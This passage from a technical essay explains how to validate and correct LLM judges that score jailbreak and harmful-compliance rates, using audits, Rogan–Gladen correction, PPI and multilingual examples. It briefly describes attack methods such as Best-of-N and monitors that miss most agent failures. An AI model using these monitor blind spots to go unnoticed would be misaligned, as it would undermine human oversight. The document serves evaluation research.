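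Evaluators can reduce the problem by labelling more of the unflagged responses. In the example, the best split of 40 labels for estimating sensitivity is about 5 flagged and 35 unflagged, based on a standard calculation of sampling error. Precision would then depend on only about five labels, so an evaluator who wants both figures needs a more even split or more labels. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends fewer human reviews in groups where the judge predicts human ratings well. The size of the group matters too. The classifier was wrong about only 5% of the unflagged responses in the example, compared with 30% of the flagged ones, but the unflagged group is nine times as large.

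In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used weights when they audited WildGuard, which they needed to detect refusals. They drew 1,200 responses from 15 models, 40% of them from cases where WildGuard and a second judge disagreed. WildGuard's accuracy was 75.8% on the raw sample and 88.0% after reweighting. They had decided to replace WildGuard if its accuracy fell below 75% on any model. Six models were below that threshold on the raw figures and none on the weighted ones, but two would have been below it if the single most heavily weighted label had been different. They had chosen to apply the rule to the weighted figures before anyone labelled a response, so they could not have picked that version for its result.

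Reweighting also requires a random draw within each group. If an evaluator picks flagged responses because they look interesting, even precision will be biased. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* makes the same point about doctors who choose patients for follow-up using more than the test result. To see how much depends on the random draw, Alonzo describes trying every possible set of labels for the unchecked cases. In the worked example, this gives a sensitivity on all 1,000 responses of anywhere from 1.6% to 98.9%. Even so, the two raw figures can't both be right, because a sensitivity of 93.3% would require a specificity of at least 91%, whatever the labels of the other 960 responses.

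### When people label only flagged responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, concludes that judges do little better than guessing when they assess attacks on a model's safety training. The researchers collected responses from four open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, to 100 HarmBench requests under five attack conditions, one of which left the request unmodified. They labelled 2,370 responses themselves, and paid annotators who had passed a ten-question quiz labelled another 4,272, bringing the total to 6,642.

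For the main test, the researchers built a balanced set of 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless for each combination of model and attack. Guessing would be 50% accurate, and the judges' overall accuracies were mostly between 51% and 59%. The HarmBench classifier correctly labeled 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to unmodified requests and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma. Changing the score at which a judge flags a response would not have helped much. In random pairs of one harmful and one harmless response from Llama-3.1-8B, a judge called JailJudge gave the harmful response the higher score between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

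People labelled only the responses that another judge had already flagged, so these figures don't describe all responses. That judge was a trained version of StrongREJECT, the evaluator from Souly and colleagues. The researchers filtered the responses because most of the others would have been obvious refusals, and labelling them would have used up the budget. But the filter greatly affects the scores. An exact copy of the StrongREJECT judge would flag all 2,746 responses and score exactly 50%, however well it did on the full set. For example, if it flagged 100 of 1,000 responses, with 22 of the flags correct and no harmful responses missed, its accuracy on all 1,000 would be 92.2%.

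A judge that makes many of the same mistakes as StrongREJECT will also score close to 50% on the balanced set. The near-chance accuracies therefore measure how well judges can correct StrongREJECT's flags, which is much harder than separating harmful responses from ordinary refusals. They also can't be used to estimate sensitivity for all harmful responses, since no person saw the ones that StrongREJECT missed.

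The counts of human labels are more informative for anyone who publishes the share of flagged responses. People rated 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful and 5,205 harmless. The text of *A Coin Flip for Safety* reverses the percentages, giving 78% harmful and 22% harmless. The harmful share is 1,437/6,642, or 21.6%, which fits the paper's statement that responses became less common as the harm rating rose. So nearly four in five of the StrongREJECT judge's flags were wrong. The 21.6% is the judge's precision, so it doesn't depend on the missing unflagged responses, but it applies only to this mix of models and attacks.

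### Other models, other attacks

*A Coin Flip for Safety* attributes the low accuracies to evaluators validating a judge on one kind of response and then using it on another. A new attack can distort the text, a new model can have a different style, and some kinds of harm, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to recognise than others. This is plausible, but the study can't show how much of the fall from the roughly 90% reported elsewhere comes from such changes and how much from the StrongREJECT filter. The differences within the labelled set are better evidence. The HarmBench classifier's 13-point gap between Llama and Gemma comes from the same judge and the same type of request, although the filter may also have worked differently on the two models.

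The first audit by Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by including unflagged responses. With the same annotators and the same 15 models, WildGuard's weighted accuracy was between 90.5% and 93.6% on five sources of prompts, but only about 84% on the two jailbreak sources. The researchers later audited 400 responses to jailbreak prompts from a wider set of 150 models. Precision was similar on one of the two sources, at 58.0% in the first audit and 55.3% in the second, but fell from 60.2% to 48.4% on the other.

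*MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, compared two judges with human labels on five models. The GPT judge's agreement with the human labels was especially low on DeepSeek and Qwen3. When the researchers ran two newer judges on these two models, the judges' estimates of the jailbreak success rate differed by about 30%.

An evaluator may also fail to find a difference between models because the sample is too small. Chang and colleagues sorted their 150 models by training data into 25 groups, each with about 16 audited responses. WildGuard's precision ranged from 1% to 89% across the groups, but a test showed that chance alone could produce a spread that wide. They did not take this to mean that WildGuard makes the same errors on every group.

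The definition of harm can also change between validation and use. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges with new information and different definitions of safety. The judges could learn from new information, but their verdicts mostly stayed the same when the context or definition conflicted with their training. An evaluator who rewrites a rubric to match a new human labelling guide therefore can't assume that the judge will follow it.

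The safest validation sample comes from the evaluation's own responses and includes every model and attack in the results. If that is too expensive, a small sample from each new model can still help detect a judge that has stopped working.

### What the annotators see

Annotators who can see the judge's label, as Dahir could in the Somali check, may copy it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect with 410 people who tagged themes in transcripts of community conversations. Those who saw tags suggested by a language model adopted them so often that the overall distribution of tags changed, and using their labels as the reference significantly raised the model's measured performance. They were also more confident but no faster. On the main dataset, tagging took an average of 66 to 91 seconds per item with suggestions and 54 seconds without,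 though part of the extra time went on a question about the suggestions.

Tagging themes is more subjective than recognising a refusal, so the effect may be smaller in a safety audit, but even a small effect would matter. In the worked example, 6 of the 20 flagged responses were harmless. If seeing the flag had led the annotator to call three of them harmful, measured precision would have been 85% instead of 70%, even though the judge was the same. Knowing which model wrote a response could also influence an annotator who expects one model to be safer, so Chang and colleagues hid both the model and the judge's label.

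The judge's labels can still help find human mistakes. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what text reveals about its speaker, annotators saw the model's labels only after recording their own. An expert then reviewed the disagreements and found that the model had caught some examples that people had overlooked. This kind of review improves the labels but biases the comparison between the person and the judge. When there are only two possible labels, every correction turns a disagreement into an agreement, and no one reviews the errors that the person and the judge share. Evaluators should therefore also review a random sample of the cases where the two agreed.

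Using several annotators reduces careless errors. If each of three people mislabels 10% of responses independently, the majority will be wrong on only 2.8%. However, a majority vote doesn't help if all three misread the same clause of the labelling guide or lack the same technical knowledge. If there are only two annotators, they have to settle disagreements by discussion or ask a third person. The labelling rules and the labels both need to be final before anyone compares the labels with the judge's.

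### An audit of 1,200 responses by two authors

Chang and colleagues took these precautions in an audit of WildGuard separate from the one that used weights. They drew 100 jailbreak prompts at random and labelled three responses from each of four models to every prompt, 1,200 in all. Two authors labelled every response independently, without seeing the judge's label, the model or each other's labels. Their kappa was 0.65 on whether a response was a refusal and 0.52 on a finer scale that separated refusal, harmful compliance, harmless compliance and incoherent text. They disagreed on 332 labels and settled them all by discussion before looking at the judge's results.

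The table below covers the 1,148 responses that were coherent according to both the authors and an automatic check. Its counts follow from the published errors, precision and recall. The positive class is any response that isn't a refusal, including harmless compliance.

| Human label | Judge: not a refusal | Judge: refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a refusal | 336 | 10 | 346 |
| Refusal | 212 | 590 | 802 |
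| Total | 548 | 600 | 1,148 |

WildGuard had a sensitivity of 97.1%, a specificity of 73.6%, a precision of 61.3% and an accuracy of 80.7%. Its false positives outnumbered its false negatives by 21 to 1, so its estimate of the non-refusal rate was 47.7%, compared with 30.1% from the human labels. Chang and colleagues don't think a difference in definitions explains the errors, because both their definition of refusal and WildGuard's include responses that redirect the user. The pattern was the same in the audit of 150 models, where the weighted rates were 54.9% from the judge and 29.7% from people.

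The judge's kappa with the final labels was 0.61, not far below the 0.65 between the two authors. These two numbers alone don't show that the judge was nearly as good as a second person. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because the final labels draw on both authors' opinions. Nearly all of the judge's errors were also in one direction, which kappa doesn't measure.

The authors' disagreements were also mostly in one direction. Of the 152 responses on which they split between refusal and harmless compliance, the same author chose refusal for 145. That author had registered the study's predictions. Across all 332 disagreements, the final label matched this author's 214 times, the other author's 102 times and neither 16 times. Both knew whose label was whose during the discussions. Their main finding, about which models share weaknesses, held with either author's labels alone. The estimate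 of the judge's specificity is less secure because it depends on which responses the authors finally labeled refusals.

### How errors in human labels bias specificity

When an annotator misses a harmful response, it joins the human negatives. If the judge correctly flags it, the evaluator counts a false positive. Let $q$ be the share of human negatives that are actually harmful. If the annotator and the judge make their errors independently, then

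$$\text{measured specificity} = (1-q)\times\text{specificity} + q\times(1-\text{sensitivity})$$

A good judge leaves few harmful responses unflagged, so the second term is small and the measured specificity is too low.

Suppose a judge has a true sensitivity of 90% and a true specificity of 95%, and an annotator misses 20% of harmful responses. If half of 1,000 responses are harmful, the annotator calls 600 of them harmless, including 100 that are harmful, so $q$ is 100/600. The measured specificity is 0.833 × 0.95 + 0.167 × 0.10, or 80.8%. The next table gives the result for this and other kinds of human error.

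| Human errors | Share truly harmful | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Misses 20% of harmful responses, independently of the judge | 10% | 90.0% | 93.2% |
| The same | 50% | 90.0% | 80.8% |
| Misses 20% of harmful responses, including all those the judge misses | 10% | 100% | 94.0% |
| The same | 50% | 100% | 87.5% |
| Calls 5% of other responses harmful, independently of the judge | 10% | 63.6% | 95.0% |
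| The same | 50% | 86.0% | 95.0% |

When the annotator misses harmful responses, the classifier's measured specificity falls, and it falls most when harm is common. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* reports the same pattern for medical tests. When the annotator labels harmless responses as harmful, measured specificity doesn't change but measured sensitivity falls. This effect is largest when harm is rare, because the few truly harmful responses are then mixed with many harmless ones that were labeled harmful.

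The rows with shared errors are the most worrying because the judge appears to find every harmful response when it actually misses one in ten. Shared errors are likely if both the person and the judge overlook harm expressed in technical or indirect language. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* has a similar constructed example, in which correlated errors raise a test's apparent sensitivity from 80% to 96%. Foody (2023) points out in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* that sensitivity and specificity are independent of prevalence only if the reference labels are perfect.

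Annotators working through large batches may miss more correct labels than they add wrong ones. In *WhoSaidIt*, the original human labels had precision above 0.9 for eight of nine categories, but their recall was often around 0.5. Those figures come from examples the researchers selected because people and the model had disagreed, so recall over the whole dataset was probably higher.

The formula can also show how labeling errors would affect the 73.6% specificity in the 1,200-response audit. If 10% of the 802 responses that the authors called refusals were really compliance, and the judge flagged these as often as other compliant responses, its true specificity would be 81%. If the 802 included all 145 responses that one author called refusals and the other called harmless compliance, and all 145 were really compliance, it would be 89%. Even then, the judge would have 71 false positives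 and only about 14 false negatives, so the direction of its bias is more certain than the size.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a judge's sensitivity and specificity to correct the judge's published rates. It treats the human labels as the truth and leaves disagreement between annotators to future work. Such a correction would be quite different with a specificity of 74% than with 89%, and the confidence interval from the validation sample would not include this uncertainty in the labels.

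## How classifier errors change the reported rate

The gap between the apparent rate and the true rate depends on the judge's sensitivity, its specificity and the prevalence of harmful compliance.

### From the true rate to the apparent rate

A judge's flags include some harmful compliances and some other responses. Write $\pi$ for prevalence, $Se$ for sensitivity, $Sp$ for specificity and $p$ for the apparent rate. Harmful compliances are a share $\pi$ of all responses, and the judge flags a fraction $Se$ of them. The rest are a share $1-\pi$, and the judge wrongly flags a fraction $1-Sp$ of those. So

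$$p = Se \times \pi + (1-Sp)(1-\pi)$$

Suppose 2% of 1,000 responses are harmful, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 18 of the 20 harmful responses and 49 of the other 980. The evaluator publishes a rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and 49 of the 67 flags are false positives.

Collecting the terms in $\pi$ gives a more useful form:

$$p = (1-Sp) + J\pi \qquad J = Se + Sp - 1$$

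Here $J$ is Youden's J. The first term is the minimum reported rate, so this judge would flag 5% of responses even from a model that never gave harmful help.

A one-point change in specificity moves the apparent rate by $1-\pi$ points, and a one-point change in sensitivity moves it by $\pi$ points. At a prevalence of $\pi = 2\%$, a change in specificity therefore has 49 times the effect of an equal change in sensitivity. The next table shows the effect of lowering each by ten points in turn.

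| True rate | Apparent rate (sensitivity 90%, specificity 95%) | With sensitivity 80% | With specificity 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.7% | 6.5% | 16.5% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 12.5% | 22.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 42.5% | 52.5% |
| 80% | 73.0% | 65.0% | 75.0% |

The first judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the crossing point, where false positives and misses cancel out:

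$$\pi^* = \frac{1-Sp}{(1-Sp)+(1-Se)}$$

For this judge, false positives and false negatives cancel out when the true rate is one third. For WildGuard, they cancel out when the true non-refusal rate is 90%, given the 97.1% sensitivity and 73.6% specificity that Chang and colleagues measured for non-refusals. Below that rate false positives outnumber false negatives, so WildGuard would overstate the non-refusal rate of almost any model.

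### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If an evaluator knows the judge's error rates, the formula can be solved for prevalence. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the result in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

$$\hat\pi = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

In the example, this is (0.067 − 0.05)/0.85, which recovers the 2%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the estimator assumes the judge does better than guessing. If $J$ is zero, the judge's flags carry no information about harm and the formula divides by zero.

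The correction is only as good as the specificity the evaluator puts into it. Here are the results for the same apparent rate of 6.7% and sensitivity of 90%:

| Assumed specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 93% | −0.4% |
| 94% | 0.8% |
| 95% | 2.0% |
| 96% | 3.1% |
| 98% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 7.4% |

Sensitivity matters much less. With specificity at 95%, changing sensitivity from 80% to 100% moves the estimate only from 2.3% to 1.8%.

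A negative estimate means that the judge flagged fewer responses than its assumed false-positive rate alone would produce. This can happen by chance when the true rate is near zero, or because specificity was higher in the evaluation than in the validation sample. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits set for a task, restricts its corrected rates to between 0 and 1. It presents the uncorrected estimate as a main result and the corrected one as a sensitivity analysis. This presentation is reasonable when the error rates come from a small pilot, provided readers can see how far apart the two estimates are.

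A small validation sample can leave the corrected rate very uncertain. In the 40-response check described earlier, the judge left all 36 harmless responses unflagged. Suppose an evaluator applies that result to a different model, whose apparent rate is 6.7%. At face value, specificity is 100% and the corrected rate is 7.4%. But the 95% interval for specificity extends down to 90.3%, and a judge with a specificity of 93.3% would flag 6.7% of responses even if none were harmful. Such a judge would leave all 36 harmless responses unflagged about 8% of the time. The evaluator therefore can't rule out that the second model never gave harmful help. Ruling it out would take at least 54 harmless responses with none flagged, before allowing for any sampling error in the 6.7% itself.

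Low sensitivity, by contrast, lowers the reported rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that monitored AI agents handling customer transactions and caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. The paper concludes that a reported rate of 0% from such a judge puts no limit on the true rate. This holds if the judge might be unable to detect the failures that are occurring, and the one-in-five figure can't rule that out because it counts kinds of failure, not individual responses. The conclusion is too strong if the judge's sensitivity is known. For example, if a judge reliably catches one failure in five and flags none of 1,000 responses, the rule of three limits the apparent rate to 0.3% and the true rate to 1.5%.

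### Intervals for the corrected rate

A corrected rate is uncertain because the evaluation is a sample and because the judge's error rates are estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* combines both in one variance. With $n$ responses in the evaluation, $m_1$ harmful responses in the validation sample and $m_0$ others, it is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\hat\pi) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\hat\pi)^2\,\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \hat\pi^2\,\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}$$

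In the same example, the evaluation has 1,000 responses, and separate validation labels cover 100 harmful responses and 100 others. The standard error of the estimated rate is 2.7 percentage points, larger than the 2% being estimated. Uncertainty about specificity accounts for 88% of the variance and uncertainty about sensitivity for less than 0.1%. The recommended method adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples, and shifts the interval's centre slightly. Here the interval runs from 0% to 6.5%.

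In the paper's simulations, the judge had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and each simulation used 1,000 responses and 200 validation labels. The corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals calculated from the judge's raw verdicts almost never did, except at a few true rates where the judge's errors cancelled out.

The interval gets shorter if the evaluator divides the labels unevenly between the classes. For a fairly accurate judge, the best division is approximately

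$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \frac{1-p}{p}\sqrt{\frac{1-Sp}{1-Se}}$$

The paper suggests labelling a pilot of about ten responses per class to estimate the error rates, then labelling the rest in this proportion. In the example the ratio is about 10 to 1, or 182 harmless responses and 18 harmful ones, and the 95% margin falls from 5.3 points to 4.1. An evaluator doesn't know a response's class until someone has labelled it, so following the rule exactly requires a stock of labelled responses. But when harm is rare, a random sample is already mostly harmless responses.

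The same 200 labels might be better used to measure the harmful rate directly. If people labelled 200 of the evaluation's responses at random and found 4 harmful, the exact interval would be about 0.5% to 5.0%, which is narrower than the corrected interval and requires no assumptions about the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* works out when the correction has lower variance than human labels alone, assuming unlimited judge labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the correction has lower variance when prevalence is between 17% and 83%. If both are 95%, the range is 6% to 94%, and if both are below about 85%, human labels alone are always better. None of the seven judges that the researchers tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, was accurate enough to beat human labelling, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough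 on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

Having to estimate the judge's error rates also makes it harder to certify that a model is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert the limit into an apparent rate and then lower it to allow for uncertainty in those error rates. For the example judge, a limit of 5% harmful compliance becomes an apparent rate of 9.25%. With 1,000 responses and 100 validation labels in each class, the judge would have to flag fewer than 5.5% of responses for the model to pass at 95% confidence. The example model has a true rate of 2% but fails because its apparent rate is 6.7%. If the judge's error rates were known exactly, the cutoff would be 7.7% and the model would pass. Feng and colleagues call the difference in performance between the tests with estimated and known error rates the "Oracle Gap".

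### Multiplying by precision

A simpler correction multiplies the apparent rate by the judge's precision. In the example, precision is 18/67, or 26.9%, and the product is 1.8%. This removes the false positives but doesn't add back the harmful responses that the judge missed, so it estimates $Se \times \pi$ instead of $\pi$. The difference is small at a sensitivity of 90%, but at 50% the corrected rate would be half the true one.

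This method only requires people to label flagged responses, but those responses must come from the same evaluation because precision depends on prevalence. If the evaluator had used a set that was half harmful, the example judge's precision would have been 94.7%, and the "corrected" rate would have been 6.3%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* used this method to compare attacks. In one comparison, the attack with the highest raw success rate, Best-of-N, had the lowest rate after correction. Best-of-N sends a model many slightly altered copies of a request, up to 10,000 in that study, and counts a success if the judge flags any of the responses, so each additional response is another chance for a false positive. A judge with 99% specificity that makes its errors independently has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless responses. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses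 for each request instead of stopping at the first. Its corrected rates still don't account for harmful responses that the judge missed.

To complete the correction, the evaluator labels a random sample of unflagged responses, estimates how many responses in that group are harmful, and adds them to the count. In the previous section's reweighted table, the judge flagged 10% of 1,000 responses. Multiplying that rate by precision gives 7.0%, and adding the estimated 45 missed responses raises it to 11.5%.

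### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced *prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, in the journal *Science* in 2023. It requires human labels on a random sample of the evaluation's own responses. The evaluator measures how far the judge's rate differs from the human rate in that sample and subtracts the difference from the judge's rate on everything else:

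$$\hat\pi_{\text{PPI}} = p - (\text{judge's rate in the sample} - \text{human rate in the sample})$$

For example, suppose the judge flags 13 of 200 sampled responses and people find 4 of the same 200 harmful. The difference is 4.5 percentage points, and subtracting it from an apparent rate of 6.7% gives 2.2%. The evaluator doesn't need to estimate sensitivity or specificity.

A refinement called PPI++ chooses how much weight to give the judge:

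$$\hat\pi_{\text{PPI++}} = \text{human rate in the sample} + \lambda\,(p - \text{judge's rate in the sample})$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples ordinary PPI has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator whenever the judge is imperfect and the labels are a random sample. They also proved that PPI++ with the best $\lambda$ is at least as good as either. For yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best $\lambda$ is equivalent in large samples to estimating the harmful share of flagged and unflagged responses separately, then averaging the two shares weighted by the size of each group.

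The next table applies their variance formulas to the example judge, for a case where people label a random sample of 200 of the 1,000 responses. The margins are normal approximations, which are rough at a prevalence of 2% because the sample would contain only about four harmful responses.

| Method | 95% margin when 2% are harmful | 95% margin when 30% are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±4.1 points | ±5.5 points |
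| Ordinary PPI | ±3.5 points | ±4.8 points |
| Human labels only | ±1.9 points | ±6.4 points |
| PPI++ | ±1.8 points | ±4.2 points |

When harm is rare, the judge's false positives add so much noise that the first two methods do worse than ignoring the judge. PPI++ avoids this by setting $\lambda$ to about 0.2, but the judge then contributes very little. At a 30% harm rate, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.7 and the judge is clearly worth using.

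Chen and colleagues found larger differences on real data. They used human choices between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with 10% of the choices as validation labels and two OpenAI models as judges. Across 1,000 random splits, the average width of a 90% interval was 0.27 to 0.30 for PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen, which is nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. The judges were poor, with $J$ between 0.14 and 0.46. The Rogan–Gladen variance grows with $1/J^2$, so the gap would be smaller with a good safety judge.

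In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) gives a rule of thumb for whether a judge is worth adding to the human labels, based on the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human labels. For yes-or-no data, this is the square of the Matthews correlation coefficient. Above 0.4 the judge saves a useful amount of labelling, and below 0.2 it isn't worth adding. The example judge's value is 0.23 at a prevalence of 2% and 0.72 at 30%. Arawjo recommends collecting at least 30 randomly chosen human labels for each condition in an experiment and applying the correction even when agreement looks high.

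PPI needs an adjustment when the judge matches every label in the sample, because there is then no difference to correct and the interval is calculated as if the judge made no errors. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to each condition's labelled sample, one false positive and one false negative, and disclosing them. The estimated bias stays at zero, but the interval then allows for errors by the judge.

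The choice between PPI and Rogan–Gladen depends mainly on where the labels came from. PPI needs a random sample of the evaluation being reported. Rogan–Gladen can use labels from an older dataset with a different share of harmful responses, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* compared the two methods on simulated data in which the true rate was 50% in the evaluation and between 25% and 75% in the validation sample. Only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased. But the simulation held the judge's error rates fixed, and in practice they can change a great deal. The HarmBench classifier's sensitivity was 97% in one study and 56% in another.

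### When comparisons survive

A biased judge may still show which of two models or attacks has the higher rate. If its error rates are the same in both groups, the false positive rate cancels out when the measured rates are subtracted, and the measured gap is $J$ times the true one, as in the argument for balanced accuracy by Collot and colleagues. Ratios are less robust. With the example judge, true rates of 2% and 4% are measured as 6.7% and 8.4%, so a doubling appears as an increase of about 25%.

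Ratios between measured rates can still be approximately correct if the judge makes almost no false positives. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) validated judges that rarely flagged an answer wrongly but missed many answers that people considered state-aligned. Each measured rate is then roughly $Se \times \pi$, so if sensitivity is the same for two rates, it cancels when one is divided by the other. Odds ratios, which the study reports, are also nearly unchanged when the rates are low. The study therefore treats its overall rate of 10.91% as a minimum but its odds ratios as approximately correct.

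In the pilot study by Zhou and colleagues, changing the judge raised the reported rate of harmful compliance from 6.4% to 17.4% across 2,376 responses from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the main contrast changed little. That contrast, the effect of translating the part of a request that describes the harmful act, fell from 0.115 to 0.099. It counted a request as successful if the judge flagged either of two responses to it.

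The same scaling helps explain why. The second judge flagged 147 of the first judge's 152 positives and 266 other responses, about 12% of those the first judge had not flagged. If those extra flags fell evenly across the translated and untranslated requests, they would shrink the contrast by 12% to 23%, depending on how often both responses to a request were flagged together, and the contrast in fact shrank by 14%. In the main study, changing the judge moved the corresponding contrasts for Gemini and DeepSeek by at most 1.1 percentage points.

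These conditions were favourable because each contrast compared versions of the same requests sent to the same model. The pilot contrast was also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.044 to 0.159 under the second judge. Nobody labelled the pilot responses by hand, so the agreement between judges shows only that they gave similar contrasts.

Comparisons between models are less reliable when their harmful rates are similar. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge six models' responses to 400 HarmBench requests, using 12 differently worded prompts with the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the prompts. The rankings were similar overall, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.89, where 1 means an identical order. DeepSeek was almost always the least safe model and MiniMax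 M2 the safest, but models with similar rates often changed places.

The sizes of the gaps changed much more than the order. The next table compares the prompts that gave DeepSeek its lowest and highest rates.

| Model | Rate with the first prompt | Rate with the second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |

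If each prompt had the same error rates on every model, the second column would be a linear function of the first. But GPT-4.1 and Kimi differ by less than a point with one prompt and by more than 12 with the other. The wording probably changed the judge's errors on some models much more than on others. Zhang had no human labels, so the results don't show which prompt was more accurate.

### When the judge's errors differ between groups

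If the judge's specificity differs between two models, the false-positive floors no longer cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other. Suppose both models have a true rate of 2% and the judge's sensitivity is 90% for both, but its specificity is 98% on model A and 93% on model B. The apparent rates are 3.8% and 8.7%, so the evaluator reports a false difference of 4.9 points. Collecting more responses narrows the confidence interval around that difference without correcting it.

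A judge that agrees closely with human labels can still produce a false difference between two conditions. Arawjo simulated experiments in which the conditions were equal but the judge had documented biases, such as a preference for longer responses. With a strong bias, a judge whose kappa with human labels was 0.81 led to a "significant" difference in about 37% of experiments, when the intended rate was 5%. Corrected tests kept the rate close to 5% if the human labels came from a random sample.

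Correcting both models with the same error rates can enlarge a false difference between them. In the example, a shared specificity of 95% gives corrected rates of −1.5% for model A and 4.3% for model B. The false difference grows from 4.9 points to 5.8 because the correction divides it by $J$, which is 0.85. If $J$ were 0.4, the corrected difference would be two and a half times the uncorrected one.

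Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case of this with MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. The judge assessed correctness, not safety, but the arithmetic is the same. On biology questions, the true accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points higher than that of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's lead were as follows.

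| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one validation set for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate validation sets | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate validation sets | 14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The raw and shared estimates put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections remove this false confidence but give an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ puts the right model ahead but overestimates its lead, and its interval misses the true value. The judge's $J$ was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, so the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from the wrong ones.

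Fiedler recommends estimating $J$ for each model, and the difference between the two values, before using one validation set for both. Biology clearly fails this check because the interval for the difference excludes zero. But a pair of models can pass the check and still give a misleading result. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the interval for the difference in $J$ included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. Two models can also have the same $J$ but different false-positive rates, if the judge has higher sensitivity and lower specificity on one of them. For rare harms, a more direct check is to compare the false-positive rates, using enough harmless responses from each model to detect a difference as large as the one the evaluator wants to report.

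## Why each language needs its own figures

Suppose an evaluator sends the same harmful requests to a model in two languages, and the model gives harmful help 5% of the time in both. The judge reads the first language well, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%. In the second language, its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 90%. The formula for the apparent rate then gives these results:

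| | First language | Second language | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Apparent rate | 6.7% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Accuracy | 97.9% | 89.5% | 93.7% |
| Precision | 71.4% | 29.6% | 43.4% |
| Rate corrected with pooled sensitivity and specificity | 0.8% | 9.2% | 5.0% |

The model appears twice as harmful in the second language, but the judge's errors account for the whole gap. A reader who saw only the pooled accuracy of nearly 94% would have no reason to doubt the gap. The last row uses the Rogan–Gladen correction with the judge's average error rates across both languages. This shared correction widens the false gap from 6.9 to 8.4 percentage points, the same effect as in the earlier comparison of two models. Correcting each language with its own error rates gives a rate of 5% for both.

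The same judge could also hide a real difference. If the true rate in the first language were 12.4%, both languages would have an apparent rate of 13.5%.

An evaluator needs about 135 harmless responses from each language to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in specificity this large. A sample of 40 spread over ten languages is far too small, and so is the Somali check of 74 responses.

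### Three judges in six African languages

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the same 50 harmful prompts in six African languages, which produced 1,500 responses. Three native speakers labelled each response as refused, jailbroken or deflected, and the majority label became the reference. The researchers excluded 85 responses on which all three annotators chose different labels. Their main judge was GPT-4.1, and they also tested Gemini 3.5 and Claude Opus 5. The next table gives each judge's agreement with the human majority.

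| Language | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.5 | Opus 5 | Most common human label | Three-way ties (of 250) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 79.8% | 75.3% | 72.0% | Refused, 61.6% | 10 |
| Hausa | 69.5% | 75.7% | 73.6% | Jailbroken, 47.6% | 8 |
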